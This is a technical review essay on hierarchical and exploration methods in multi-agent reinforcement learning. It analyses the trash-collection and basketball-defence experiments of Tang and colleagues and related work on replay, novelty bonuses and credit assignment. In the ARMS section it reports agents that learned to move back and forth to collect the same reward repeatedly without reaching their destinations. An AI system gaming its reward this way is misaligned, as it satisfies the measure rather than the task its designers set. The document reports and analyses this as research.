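In the standard version, R is itself discounted: R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1). Tang and colleagues sum the rewards inside the goal without discounting them. This makes no difference for a robot delivering its own can, because the reward comes from put-down, which lasts a single step.

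Take a robot that is carrying a can and chooses to move to a bin. It arrives after five steps, having received no reward. Its best next goal is put-down, which it values at 0.5, the reward for a delivery. With the high-level discount factor of 0.95, the target is

y = 0 + 0.95⁵ × 0.5 = 0.774 × 0.5 = 0.387

If the robot's estimate for moving to the bin was 0.2, the error is 0.187. Tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the estimate to about 0.219. Tang and colleagues instead train a neural network towards the same kind of target.

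Once the estimates have settled, and ignoring the second can, the four decisions in a twelve-step delivery have these values:

| Goal | Steps it takes | Value when chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Move to can | 5 | 0.284 |
| Pick up | 1 | 0.368 |
| Move to bin | 5 | 0.387 |
| Put down | 1 | 0.5 |

In a table with one update per visit, the reward first changes the value of the first of these decisions on the fourth delivery. A flat learner following the same route would need twelve deliveries for the reward to change the value of its first step.

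Longer decisions do not remove the noise from a shared reward. If both robots receive the reward for each delivery, and the teammate delivers its can during those five steps, the target rises from 0.387 to 0.887. The robot then credits its own walk to the bin for its teammate's delivery.

A badly trained low level causes another kind of error. Suppose the robot wanders for 15 steps without reaching the bin, and moving to the bin is still its best option, valued at 0.2. The target is then 0.95¹⁵ × 0.2, or about 0.09, so the update lowers the value of the goal even though it was the right choice. The high level's environment keeps changing while the low level learns, even if the teammate's behaviour stays the same.

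Tang and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up of 50,000 updates to the low-level policies, while the high-level policies chose goals at random. Elsewhere they say that they updated the networks every 20 steps. If they also did so during the warm-up, it lasted a million steps, or 10,000 full episodes in Room or Ring. After that, both levels learned together.

The robots were also not fully independent, because they shared network weights at both levels. One robot's experience therefore changed the other's policy.

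### What happened

The flat learners struggled to earn any positive reward in all three tasks, and adding prioritised replay made no visible difference. The hierarchical learners did well in all three, and came close to the best possible result in Room and Coordination even though they still chose at random 10 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues describe the performance in Ring as good, but don't claim it was close to the best possible.

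These results are averages over five random seeds, which would be a small sample for comparing similar methods. Here, though, one method earned almost nothing while the other nearly completed two of the tasks.

Much of the gain probably came before the high level had learned anything. If a robot's low-level policies always work and its teammate leaves its can alone, picking at random among six goals (two cans, two bins, pick-up and put-down) takes roughly 40 to 50 choices on average to deliver a can. At three or four steps per choice, a 100-step episode allows about 25 to 33 choices. Even with a random high-level policy, the robot should therefore deliver a can every two or three episodes, so rewards would no longer be rare after the warm-up.

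The high-level policies still had to learn an efficient order of goals, and the robots had to avoid chasing the same can. They must usually have managed this in Room, since they came close to the best score. Seeing each other's positions, though not each other's goals, may have helped them divide the cans.

The Coordination task is a weaker test than it looks. Both robots must learn to use the upper bin to perform near-optimally, but the payoffs make this easy to learn, because robots that start by choosing between the bins at random already do better on average with the upper one.

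A harsher penalty for using different bins would not make robots that start by choosing bins at random settle on the lower bin. If the reward for a mismatch is m, the upper bin averages (1 + m)/2 with a random teammate and the lower bin averages (0.5 + m)/2, so the upper bin is better by 0.25 whatever the value of m. Robots might still settle on the lower bin if it were much nearer, because most of their early deliveries would end up there.

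To reproduce relative overgeneralisation, the task would need a third option like action C in the climbing game, such as a bin that paid a moderate amount whatever the teammate did. Tang and colleagues did not test their learners on such a payoff. Their result shows that hierarchical independent learners can agree on the better of two bins when nothing biases them towards the worse one.

### Exploration or coordination?

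In Room and Ring, a robot can ignore its teammate, deliver one can and receive 0.5. Even two robots that coordinated badly, such as by always heading for the same can, would therefore earn something. Flat learners that earn almost nothing have a more basic problem than poor coordination, because they are not delivering cans at all, most likely because they rarely or never deliver one by chance while exploring.

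The older single-agent results support this explanation. The flat vehicle in the factory hardly delivered anything, and the flat DQN scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, even though neither had a teammate to coordinate with.

A teammate could still make things worse. A randomly moving robot might carry off a can just as the other was about to reach it. And if a robot did deliver a can, its teammate's changing behaviour might make the success hard to repeat. The results for two flat robots can't rule out these effects, but they give no particular reason to think they were large.

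In Coordination, the two problems are harder to separate, because the first reward appears to require two deliveries in the same 50-step episode. This makes the reward much rarer, even before the robots have to agree on a bin. Suppose each robot, acting at random, delivers a can in one episode out of a thousand. If their successes are independent, both deliver in only one episode out of a million. If a hierarchy raises each robot's chance to one in five, both deliver in one episode out of 25.

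So the experiment is good evidence that this hierarchy solved an exploration problem. It provides much less evidence about whether the hierarchy makes coordination easier once the robots are earning rewards. Any such benefit may be limited, since the selfish vehicles in the factory had a hierarchy and still clashed over jobs.

### What else changed along with the hierarchy

Temporal abstraction was only one of several differences between the two kinds of learner:

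| | Flat learner | Hierarchical learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Task reward | Task reward at the high level, and 1 or −0.01 per step at the low level |
| Input | The grid | The grid, plus the goal's position at the low level |
| Choices | Seven primitive actions | Hand-written goals, then primitive actions |
| Warm-up | None described | 50,000 low-level updates |
| Exploration rate falls from 1 to 0.1 over | 100,000 updates | 100,000 updates at the high level and 10,000 at the low level |
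| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 at the high level and 0.9 at the low level |
| Units in the two network layers | 128 and 128 | 64 and 64 at each level |

Some of these differences did not put the flat learner at an obvious disadvantage. Its discount factor gave more weight to distant rewards. At the start, the 0.5 reward for a delivery on the twelfth step would have a discounted value of 0.448 for the flat learner and 0.284 for the high-level policy. The flat learner's network was also larger than either of the hierarchical learner's two networks.

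The hand-written goals matter more, because a flat robot has to learn that cans and bins are important from a reward it rarely receives. The extra input layer shows the low-level policy exactly where to go. Unlike the factory hierarchy, this one leaves nothing out of the grid, so the low-level policy still has to learn what to ignore.

The intrinsic reward is also a major advantage. The hierarchical robot receives feedback at every step, and a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a place the high level has chosen. It collects these rewards throughout the warm-up, whether or not anyone delivers a can, while the flat robot's feedback is almost always zero. A learner might do much better with this extra reward even if it still made every decision one step at a time.

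### Experiments that would separate the causes

The simplest missing control is a single flat robot trained alone in Room or Ring. If it also earned almost nothing, the failure would be due to poor exploration. If it learned to deliver cans but a pair of flat robots did not, the pair's failure would be due to interference between them. Training a single hierarchical robot as well would show whether the advantage of the hierarchy grows when a second robot is added.

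Another control would give two flat robots the same kind of intrinsic reward as the hierarchical ones. A robot that received 1 every time it reached a can might learn to step on and off the same square, so it could instead receive the reward once for reaching each can and once for bringing that can to a bin. The flat robot's input should also mark its current target, to match the hierarchical robot's information, and a fixed rule could change the target from can to bin after a pick-up. If the flat robots did as well as the hierarchical ones, the extra reward and target information would be enough to explain the result. If they still did much worse, that would be stronger evidence that the longer decisions themselves help.

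Replacing the cans and bins on the hand-written list with arbitrary squares could test the list's value. The robot would still commit to a destination for up to 15 steps, but the designer would no longer tell it which places mattered. A large drop in performance would mean that much of the benefit came from the designer's knowledge of the task.

To account for the warm-up, the fairest comparison would count every time step, including those before the high level starts to learn, so that the flat robots receive as much experience as the hierarchical ones. More experience might not help the flat robots much if they seldom reached a reward, but without this control the hierarchical robots may simply have had a head start.

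None of these changes would test high-level coordination. To test it, two hierarchical robots could learn with and without access to each other's current goals, as the cooperative and selfish vehicles did in the factory. Adding a third bin with a safe but mediocre reward would make the test more informative, because the robots would then have to risk a mismatch to discover the best outcome.

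## Why prioritised replay and novelty bonuses may not help

If flat robots earn almost nothing because they rarely deliver a can, a designer could try two established methods to improve their exploration or help them learn more from their few successes, without adding a hierarchy. Prioritised replay trains a learner more often on experience that it predicted badly. SimHash groups similar states and counts visits to each group, so an algorithm can give a bonus for reaching unfamiliar ones. Tang and colleagues report in a single sentence that the two methods gave their flat learners "no apparent improvement".

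Little published evidence supports that sentence. The first version of the paper plots results for independent learners that combine prioritised replay with double DQN, a variant of DQN that chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another to avoid inflated values. These learners did no better than plain DQN. The paper gives no curves or settings for SimHash, so readers can't tell how large the bonus was, how finely the method divided up the states, or whether other settings would have worked.

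### The odds of a first success

A delivery slightly shorter than the twelve-step one described earlier might take eight steps: three moves to a can, a pick-up, three moves to a bin and a put-down. A flat robot that chooses at random among seven actions has one chance in 7⁸, or 5,764,801, of producing that exact sequence. If two robots act independently, the chance that both produce their sequences in the same attempt is the square of that.

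A robot that chooses among six goals needs only four correct choices, and its chance, calculated earlier, is one in 324.

| | Correct choices needed | One agent succeeds | Two agents both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 8, from 7 actions | 1.7 in 10 million | 3 in 100 trillion |
| Goals | 4, from 6 goals | 0.3 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |

The last figure ignores clashes. Two robots that pick cans at random choose the same one half the time, which would halve their chance.

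The flat robots' true odds are better than this because they can take other routes and try again. The odds for goals also assume that the robots can already reach cans and bins. But even if other routes and retries raised a flat robot's chance a thousandfold, to 1.7 in 10,000, a pair would still succeed together only about three times in 100 million attempts.

Goals improve one robot's odds by a factor of about 18,000 and a pair's by the square of that, which is over 300 million. The improvement grows with team size because every member has to succeed in the same attempt, and it doesn't depend on how well the robots agree on a plan.

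### Prioritised replay needs a success to work with

Prioritised replay does not improve these odds directly. It changes which stored transitions the network trains on, and the robot acts differently only once that training has changed its estimates. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw stored transition i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

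Here δᵢ is the prediction error, the term in brackets in the Q-learning update. The constant ε is a small number, unrelated to the exploration rate, that ensures every transition can still be sampled. The exponent α controls how strongly the method favours large errors. When α is zero, the method samples uniformly, and Schaul and colleagues used 0.6 for this version on Atari games. Because frequent sampling distorts what the network learns, the method also shrinks the updates for transitions it draws often.

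Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. But if estimates start at zero, they produce no errors before the first reward, so the method samples uniformly. A neural network starts with small random estimates, which produce errors of different sizes, but these differences come from the network's initial weights and can't be used to work out where the cans should go.

The best-known demonstration of prioritised replay starts after the first success, so it does not test whether the method helps an agent find the reward. In the Blind Cliffwalk task, an agent faces a row of n states. In each state, one action leads onwards and the other ends the episode, so random play reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Schaul and colleagues filled a replay memory with transitions, exactly one of which had earned the reward, and found that Q-learning then needed far fewer updates with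 prioritised sampling than with uniform sampling.

Suppose a flat robot does deliver a can. Its buffer holds 10,000 transitions and the network trains once every 20 steps, so each transition stays in the buffer for 500 updates. Tang and colleagues don't give the batch size, but with the common choice of 32, uniform sampling would make 16,000 draws in that time, or about 1.6 for each stored transition. The standard DQN for Atari replays each transition about eight times and keeps it for a million steps.

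The reward spreads back through the delivery one step at a time, so each of the eight steps needs at least one update, in order from the last step to the first. At 1.6 replays per transition, the reward spreads back only 1.6 steps on average before the delivery drops out of the buffer. It reaches the first move in about one case in 4,000.

This calculation treats every situation separately, as a table of values would. A neural network also changes its estimates for similar situations, which could speed up the process. However, a single update usually closes only a small part of the gap.

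Prioritised replay should help at this stage. If the put-down has an error of 0.5 and typical transitions have errors of 0.01, an α of 0.6 makes the put-down about ten times as likely to be sampled as a typical transition. However, new transitions enter the buffer at the highest priority so that each is replayed at least once. With 20 new transitions for every batch of 32, these first replays fill about 20 of the 32 places. The put-down would then get perhaps seven replays, instead of 1.6 under uniform sampling.

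Prioritised replay helps the earlier steps of the delivery less, because it recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. The last move before the put-down earned no reward and had a small error at first, so it keeps a low priority even after the value of the put-down has risen. Schaul and colleagues point out this weakness in a version that always replays the transition with the largest error, and they sample at random partly to avoid it. In the flat robots' small buffer, however, an ordinary transition would be replayed only about 0.6 times on average after its first viewing.

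The failure of prioritised replay therefore fits the idea that the flat robots hardly ever delivered a can, but doesn't prove it. With so little training on each transition, the robots could also have failed to learn from many successes. A larger buffer and more frequent updates would have made the test more informative.

### Old experience with new teammates

In a team, old transitions also reflect how the teammates used to behave, so some researchers switched replay off. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) describes the milder remedy of keeping only recent transitions. Both remedies lose much of the benefit of replay, especially when successes are rare.

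In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) tried to correct old data instead, and tested their methods on battles in the strategy game StarCraft. One method, importance sampling, multiplies each update by the probability that the teammates would take their recorded actions now, divided by the probability when those actions were recorded.

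For example, suppose that a teammate with seven actions used to choose at random and now explores only 10 per cent of the time. The weight is 0.914 ÷ 0.143, or 6.4, if the recorded action is the one the teammate now prefers, and 0.1 otherwise. The network therefore learns mostly from the few old transitions that match the teammate's present habits. Foerster and colleagues found that the weights varied more as exploration fell and that, in networks without memory, the method did only slightly better than ordinary replay.

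Their other method adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, such as the training iteration and the current exploration rate. The network can then learn that the same situation was worth less when teammates were less trained, while still using the whole buffer. Adding importance sampling to the fingerprints did not improve results further. Another approach, concurrent replay, samples the same time steps for every agent.

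Prioritised replay might make outdated experience more harmful. If a teammate used to block a doorway and no longer does, old transitions from that doorway will conflict with the current estimates, and the method will replay them more often because their prediction errors are large. Schaul and colleagues warn that prediction error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

But outdated replay data is unlikely to be the main reason for a score of zero. If every reward in the buffer is zero, old transitions are no more misleading about the reward than new ones. The problem becomes serious once the team starts to succeed and the robots adapt to each other.

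### Paying for unfamiliar states

A novelty bonus can help before the first success, because it gives the learner something to pursue when the task pays nothing. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, a group unrelated to the trash-collection study, add this bonus to the reward for reaching state s:

r⁺(s) = β / √n(φ(s))

The function φ assigns a code to the state, n counts how often that code has occurred, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth.

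SimHash computes the code as φ(s) = sgn(A g(s)). It converts the state s into a vector g(s), multiplies the vector by a matrix A of fixed random numbers, and keeps only the sign of each result. If A has k rows, the code has k bits. States whose vectors point in similar directions tend to get the same code and so share a count. A larger k separates states more finely.

The method often worked for single agents. An ordinary learner failed completely on four control tasks with sparse rewards, but reached the goal in all of them when SimHash was added. On the Atari game *Freeway*, the bonus raised the average score from 16.5 to 31.6.

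SimHash's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* depended heavily on how it grouped states. It scored 0 with raw pixels, the same as with no bonus, 75 with learned image features, and 238 with hand-designed ones. A different method of estimating visit counts scored 3,439.

A learner also has to reach a new state before it can receive the bonus. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues acknowledge that uninformed exploration is therefore "still a necessity at the beginning". The bonus can draw a robot back to the edge of the area it knows, but whether it then goes beyond that edge still depends partly on chance.

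SimHash would suit the trash room poorly if it used the robots' grid layers directly. In a room with two robots, two cans, two bins and 20 wall squares, the input would have 26 ones and zeros everywhere else. When a robot takes a step, a 1 moves to a different entry, which turns the vector by about 16 degrees. A jump across the whole room would turn it by the same amount. If picking up a can simply erases it from the can layer, the vector turns by only 11 degrees. The SimHash code would therefore be more likely to change after an ordinary step than after a pick-up, which matters far more to the task.

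A teammate creates a further problem because its movements make states look new. If a robot stays on one square for 100 steps, alone and with a separate count for each state, its bonus shrinks with each visit and totals about 18.6β. If a teammate reaches a new square at every step, the whole grid looks different each time, and the robot can collect 100β without moving.

The designer could count only the robot's own position and what it is carrying. The robot would then get no bonus for its teammate's movements, but the count would also miss new combinations of the two robots' behaviour. In the Coordination task, a robot that has often visited the upper bin would get little bonus for going there again, even if its teammate was heading there with the other can for the first time.

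The size of the bonus matters too. With β at 0.01, an episode of 100 new states gives 1 in bonuses, twice the reward for delivering a can. A much smaller bonus may be too weak to change what the robots do. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, found similar sensitivity in a task where eight agents had to pass through a narrow corridor from both ends. The agents explored effectively with the novelty bonus weighted at 0.1, but weights of 0.02 and 1 both gave worse results.

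They also warn of something like the alter-exploration problem. If one agent's search for new states temporarily lowers the team's reward, its partners may change their behaviour in response, and existing coordination can collapse.

Finally, a DQN that stores bonuses with its transitions may train on outdated bonuses. A state that was new when the robot stored the transition may have had hundreds of visits by the time the transition is replayed. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues tested SimHash with a policy-gradient algorithm that collects fresh data for each update, so this problem did not arise in their experiments. A DQN could avoid it by recalculating each bonus from the current count, but Tang and colleagues don't say whether their flat learners did so.

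### Exploration designed for teams

Other exploration methods have helped teams without a hierarchy of goals and skills. Several of them change what counts as worth exploring.

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced CMAE, which gives the whole team one rarely visited state as a shared goal. CMAE chooses this goal by counting visits in restricted spaces, which include only part of the full state. In an 11 × 11 room, for example, the positions of two robots and two cans have up to 214 million combinations, but the position of one can has only 121. Counts of that can's positions could show that it has never been near a bin long before counts of all the combinations became useful.

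CMAE searches small spaces first and expands them through what Amato calls a "space tree". The agents learn one set of policies for reaching the shared goals and another for the task. This made exploration more efficient in sparse-reward tasks, but Amato notes doubts about how well the method scales and says that building the tree requires domain knowledge. Choosing which parts of the state to count may therefore help the agents as much as writing a list of goals.

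Another approach rewards each agent for what it adds to the team's exploration. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, compare an agent's current observation with the one it would have had if it had stayed as it was a step earlier:

rᵢ = log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the agent's current observation, õᵢ is its previous one, and o₋ᵢ is what its teammates observe now. The method estimates the two likelihoods by counting similar observations from earlier in the episode, then reverses the sign of the difference and makes the result positive. The reward is about 1.56 if the current observation has two close matches and the previous one has nine, and about 0.23 if the counts are swapped. It therefore favours observations that are rarer than the previous one, although the paper's prose describes it as favouring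 observations that fit better with the team's behaviour.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested the method on rovers that had to observe a distant target together. With a single target, the team earned 1 if enough rovers arrived at once and 0 otherwise. When the task required three to six rovers, rovers that sought only individual novelty clustered in the same areas and failed, while those with the team-based reward learned to reach the target together. With two targets, individual novelty worked moderately well, but the team-based reward still did better. The results are averages over ten training runs.

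This is good evidence that individual novelty can fail where a reward for joint exploration succeeds. But the rovers trained with MAPPO, so they were not independent learners. In the rover task, the exploration reward also counted only when a rover came within range of a target, so it relied on the designers' knowledge of which places mattered. The method did better than individual novelty in three other games without using such knowledge.

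The closest counter-evidence to the 2018 result comes from independent DQNs. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent five Q-networks instead of one. While exploring, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

mean(Q) + β × standard deviation(Q)

where the mean and the standard deviation are taken over the five estimates. If lifting a heavy object works only when a teammate lifts too, the rewards for trying will vary, and the networks should disagree about its value. Suppose that they value lifting at 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and all value a step to the right at 0.1. Lifting has the lower mean, 0.08, but its standard deviation is about 0.12. With β at 1, its score is about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the step, so the agent tries to lift.

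The method, called EMAX, also averages the five estimates when it calculates training targets, and takes a majority vote among the networks once exploration is over. Across 21 tasks, it improved the final results of independent DQN by 60 per cent on average, with gains in 18 of them. It improved VDN, a method that adds up the agents' values, by 47 per cent, and QMIX by 538 per cent. The QMIX figure is so high partly because ordinary QMIX earned no reward in several tasks.

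In simulated warehouses with sparse rewards, adding EMAX increased the reward earned by independent DQN by 330 per cent and by VDN by 252 per cent. In the larger warehouses, independent DQN with EMAX outperformed all the other algorithms in the comparison, including IPPO and MAPPO. Only the EMAX versions of VDN and QMIX learned to solve a task in which four agents had to push a boulder in the same direction at the same time. None of the methods without EMAX earned a positive reward in that task.

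These results show that better exploration and more stable training can help flat deep Q-learners with sparse rewards, even when each learns its own values, though these agents shared their networks, as the trash-collecting robots did. Only some of the gains come from exploration. When Schäfer and colleagues replaced parts of the method in two tasks, the averaged training targets were important in both, while the exploration rule made a large difference in one and little in the other. Using five networks also nearly doubled the training time, from 16.8 to 33.0 seconds per 10,000 steps.

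### Filling in the reward

An algorithm can try to learn a more informative version of the task's own reward instead of adding a novelty bonus. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) train a network to predict which of two stretches of behaviour received more reward. The network scores each action, and the agents learn from these scores instead of the original reward.

In tests of the method, teams had to reach a succession of destinations on a 20 × 20 map without colliding. The agents earned a reward of 0.01 for each point they reached along a planned route, but received the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. A team of 16 agents trained by IPPO collected an average of 2,156 by the end of training with the method, compared with 1,213 when it learned directly from the delayed reward. With a delay of 30 steps, the averages were 1,800 and 763.

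The agents sometimes earned a higher reward without reaching their destinations. At the original exploration setting, the 16 agents together reached about one destination every two 256-step episodes. Many had learned to move back and forth, repeatedly collecting the reward for the same point. With much stronger exploration, the team reached about eight destinations per episode. Abboud and Gal suggest that the learned reward and the agents' behaviour had been reinforcing each other, because the network kept training on the same narrow set of movements.

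This problem is also easier than the trash room because the agents earned small rewards all the time and only had to wait for them. In the trash room, a flat robot that never delivers a can always gets zero reward, so a network can't learn which behaviour is better by comparing rewards.

Even a perfect version of the method would not remove bad equilibria. Abboud and Gal prove that the game keeps the same Nash equilibria if the new reward ranks an agent's possible trajectories exactly as the old one did, whatever fixed policies its teammates follow. The proof assumes that the environment and the policies are deterministic. The good solutions are preserved, but if two robots have settled on the lower bin, neither robot would have a reason to switch alone.

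Son and colleagues limit exploration to manage the conflict between reward and novelty. For each action, their method compares the improvement in task reward with the novelty added beyond an "exploration budget", and learns from whichever is smaller. It raises the budget only after episodes whose task reward exceeds a running standard. Across several tasks, this worked better than a simple weighted sum of reward and novelty, and it improved both IPPO and MAPPO. But if every episode has zero reward, none can exceed the standard, so the budget doesn't rise. The method is therefore better suited to protecting teamwork that has begun to form than to finding a first reward.

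### How many rounds exploration needs

Adding more explorers might also improve poor odds, but it works well only if they can learn from one another between attempts. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) study agents that explore separate copies of the same environment and pool their observations after each round. The agents ignore rewards and try to learn enough about the environment to plan for any reward someone might later specify. Since each agent acts in its own copy, they have no joint action to coordinate.

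Let H be the number of steps in an episode, A the number of actions and ρ the number of rounds. Barnea and colleagues prove that with fewer than H rounds, any method needs at least about A^(H/ρ)/ρ agents in the worst case, ignoring a constant factor. For seven actions and eight steps, the formula gives:

| Rounds of exploration | Agents needed per round, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 million |
| 2 | 1,200 |
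| 4 | 12 |

With H rounds, the number of agents no longer has to grow exponentially with the length of the task. Barnea and colleagues' algorithm uses the first round to learn what happens at the first step. It then uses that knowledge to send agents to particular states at the second step, and so on until the last step. A robot exploring at random doesn't use its earlier attempts to direct later ones.

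The guarantee is impractical for small problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs S⁶H⁶A/ε² agents per round, where S is the number of states, H the number of steps, A the number of actions and ε the permitted error. With 100 states, eight steps and seven actions, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ agents before dividing by ε², far more than the 5.8 million possible action sequences. The algorithm has an advantage in longer tasks because the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of agents. At 100 steps, the formula gives about 7 × 10²⁴ agents, compared with about 3 × 10⁸⁴ possible sequences.

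Choosing goals instead of primitive actions shortens the task. If each completed goal counts as one step, an eight-action delivery becomes four choices among six goals, and the one-round bound falls from 5.8 million agents to about 1,300. The agents would still need low-level skills that reliably reach each goal.

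## Basketball defence: what the skills and the choice of goals each contribute

Tang and colleagues ran a second test in *Fever Basketball*, a commercial online game. Three learning agents defend against three opponents that follow the game's built-in attacking policy, which is much stronger than an ordinary human player. One defending team had trained low-level skills but picked its goals at random, so its results give an estimate of how much the skills achieve before the agents learn to choose goals well.

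### The defenders' task

A round lasts up to 20 seconds. The defenders receive a reward only at the end, −1 if the opponents scored and +1 if they did not. At each time step, a defender has 18 primitive actions: do nothing, hold a defensive stance, move in one of eight directions, or make a defensive move in one of the same eight. Defenders cannot choose to block or steal, but the game can trigger either when a defender is well placed, so they mainly have to learn where to position themselves.

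Each hierarchical defender has six possible goals, since it can either run to or closely guard any of the three opponents. A goal lasts 15 steps unless the round ends or the opponents pass the ball. To pursue the goal, the low-level policy chooses among nine of the primitive actions. It receives 26 numbers describing the defender and its target. The high-level policy, which chooses the goal, receives 50 numbers covering the ball, the remaining time and all six players.

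The intrinsic reward is 2 for each step in a "good defence area" and −0.01 for each step outside it. A defender is in the area if it is within 1.5 metres of its target and the two players' angles to the basket differ by less than 7.5 degrees. If the target is six metres from the basket, the defender can be about 80 centimetres to either side of the line from the target to the rim. A close-guarding goal adds another 2 for a block or steal. A defender that stayed in the area for a whole goal would receive 30, whereas the game gives a single +1 or −1 per round.

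The high level uses the same update rule as in the trash room, but each defender has its own high-level network and the team shares only the low-level networks. This makes the defenders closer to true independent learners than the trash-collecting robots were. Training again began with a warm-up. For 200,000 low-level updates, the defenders chose goals at random.

### How far the skills go alone

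The results are averages over five training runs. The block rate counts blocks and steals together, as a percentage of rounds.

| Team | Opponents' shots that missed | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat independent learners | 25% | 2% |
| Trained skills, random goals | 43% | 16% |
| Hierarchical independent learners | 50% | 27% |
| Hierarchy with communication (h-Comm) | 55% | 34% |
| Hierarchy with QMIX (h-Qmix) | 55% | 30% |

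The first version of the paper gives slightly higher block rates for two of these teams, 18 per cent for random goals and 34 per cent for h-Qmix.

The hierarchical independent learners raised the miss rate by 25 points over the flat ones. Trained skills with random goals account for 18 of those points, or 72 per cent. For blocks, the skills account for 14 of the 25 points, or 56 per cent (64 per cent with the first version's figure).

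In the team with random goals, the high-level policy learned nothing, and the low-level policies learned only from the intrinsic reward, not from the game's own reward. The largest single improvement in the table therefore came from rewarding defenders for standing where the designers already knew they should stand. The defenders did not have to discover which behaviour stopped the opponents from scoring, or learn to work together.

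Random goals also spread a team out fairly well. If each of three defenders picks an opponent at random, they pick three different ones only 22 per cent of the time, but they cover 2.1 of the three on average. The chance that at least one defender picks the player with the ball is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 per cent, so a team with good skills and no plan would often have someone heading for that player.

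In the independent team, learning to choose goals added 7 points to the miss rate. Learned coordination can have contributed at most those 7 points, because the low-level policies' input leaves out the defender's teammates, so they can't coordinate. Some of the 7 points may not come from coordination, since guarding the player with the ball, for example, is often a good choice whatever the teammates do. Even with communication or QMIX, learned goal choice accounts for at most 12 points of a 30-point gain.

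The smaller differences are less certain. Each figure covers the last 200 rounds of each of five runs, or 1,000 rounds in all. If every round had one shot, the difference between two miss rates near 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 18-point gain from skills is far too large to be luck, and the 7-point gain from choosing goals probably is too. The 5-point gain from communication could more easily be luck, especially since this calculation ignores any extra variation between training runs.

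More recent experiments also suggest that the low-level reward matters most. *Select-to-Act* (2026) normally trains both levels of its hierarchy on a learned reward, which gives more guidance than the environment's own. Switching the high level back to the environment's reward made little difference, but removing the learned reward from both levels greatly reduced the win rate.

Rewards for subtasks can help teams without a hierarchy too. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) trained five methods on a collaborative grid task. All five, including VDN and QMIX, which choose primitive actions directly, completed the task when agents were rewarded for finishing its subtasks. These methods used centralised training, so the result doesn't show how flat independent defenders would have done with a reward for good positioning, but it makes that missing comparison more important.

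Coordination seems to matter more in the full game, where the agents also attack. In *Fever Basketball*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2020) first trained a separate learner for each phase of play, such as attack, defence and chasing a loose ball. These players tended to play solo and won about 30 per cent of their three-a-side matches against humans. The researchers then replaced them with agents that linked the values of successive phases and had a higher-level policy for passing. The win rate rose to almost 70 per cent, though it fell again as the test went on. These matches can't separate the effects of the two changes, but in separate matches against the game's hardest bots, agents with both changes clearly did better than agents that only linked the phases.

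### Why the flat defenders learned so little

Every round of basketball ended in a reward of +1 or −1, and the opponents missed a quarter of their shots anyway, so the flat defenders can't have gone without rewards as a flat robot in the trash room might. Their difficulty was working out which of their many moves had affected the result.

A rough calculation shows how weak this signal is. Suppose one defender finds a position that raises the miss rate from 25 to 30 per cent. Its average reward rises by only 0.1, while the reward for any single round is either 1 or −1. To tell the two positions apart with reasonable confidence, the defender would need about 640 rounds in each, provided its teammates did not change their behaviour. With the intrinsic reward, it learns after a single step whether it is standing in the right place.

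Tang and colleagues also tried flat versions of QMIX and of CommNet, a method in which agents learn to communicate, and neither did better than the flat independent learners. Both methods are designed to improve coordination, so they should have helped if poor coordination had been the main obstacle. Their failure suggests that the main obstacle was the sparse reward, specifically its delay, since the reward itself was easy to find.

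Jia and colleagues offer another possible reason for QMIX's failure. They found that independent learners generally beat VDN and QMIX in *Fever Basketball*, and they attribute this to the game's timing. A shot takes longer than a step, so teammates finish their actions at different moments, and methods that learn from joint actions have no obvious moment at which to record one. They tried two ways of assembling joint records, but the independent learners still did better. Uneven timing might therefore have hurt flat QMIX in the defence test, if its actions also varied in length. It would not explain why the independent learners failed there, because they don't need to align their records.

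An algorithm can also try to divide credit for the final result among the agents without a hierarchy. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) describes a method that learns a separate reward for each agent by comparing completed episodes. It reports the best average results in most of its tests with feedback only at the end. The method uses centralised training, but it addresses the same problem as the designers' reward for good positioning.

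### Adding communication or a shared value

h-Comm adds communication to the high-level policies. It adapts CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. Before choosing a goal, defender i receives

cᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ i

where N is the number of defenders and hₖ is the hidden state of defender k, meaning the numbers that its network has computed from its observation. With three defenders, each receives the average of the other two's hidden states. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers should mean. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

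A lever-pulling game shows why this could help defenders divide up their opponents. Sukhbaatar and colleagues drew five agents at a time from a pool of 500 and had each pull one of five levers. The reward was proportional to the number of different levers pulled, and each agent could see only its own identity. Agents trained without communication pulled 59 per cent of the levers, less than the 67 per cent expected from random choice. Agents trained with CommNet pulled 94 per cent.

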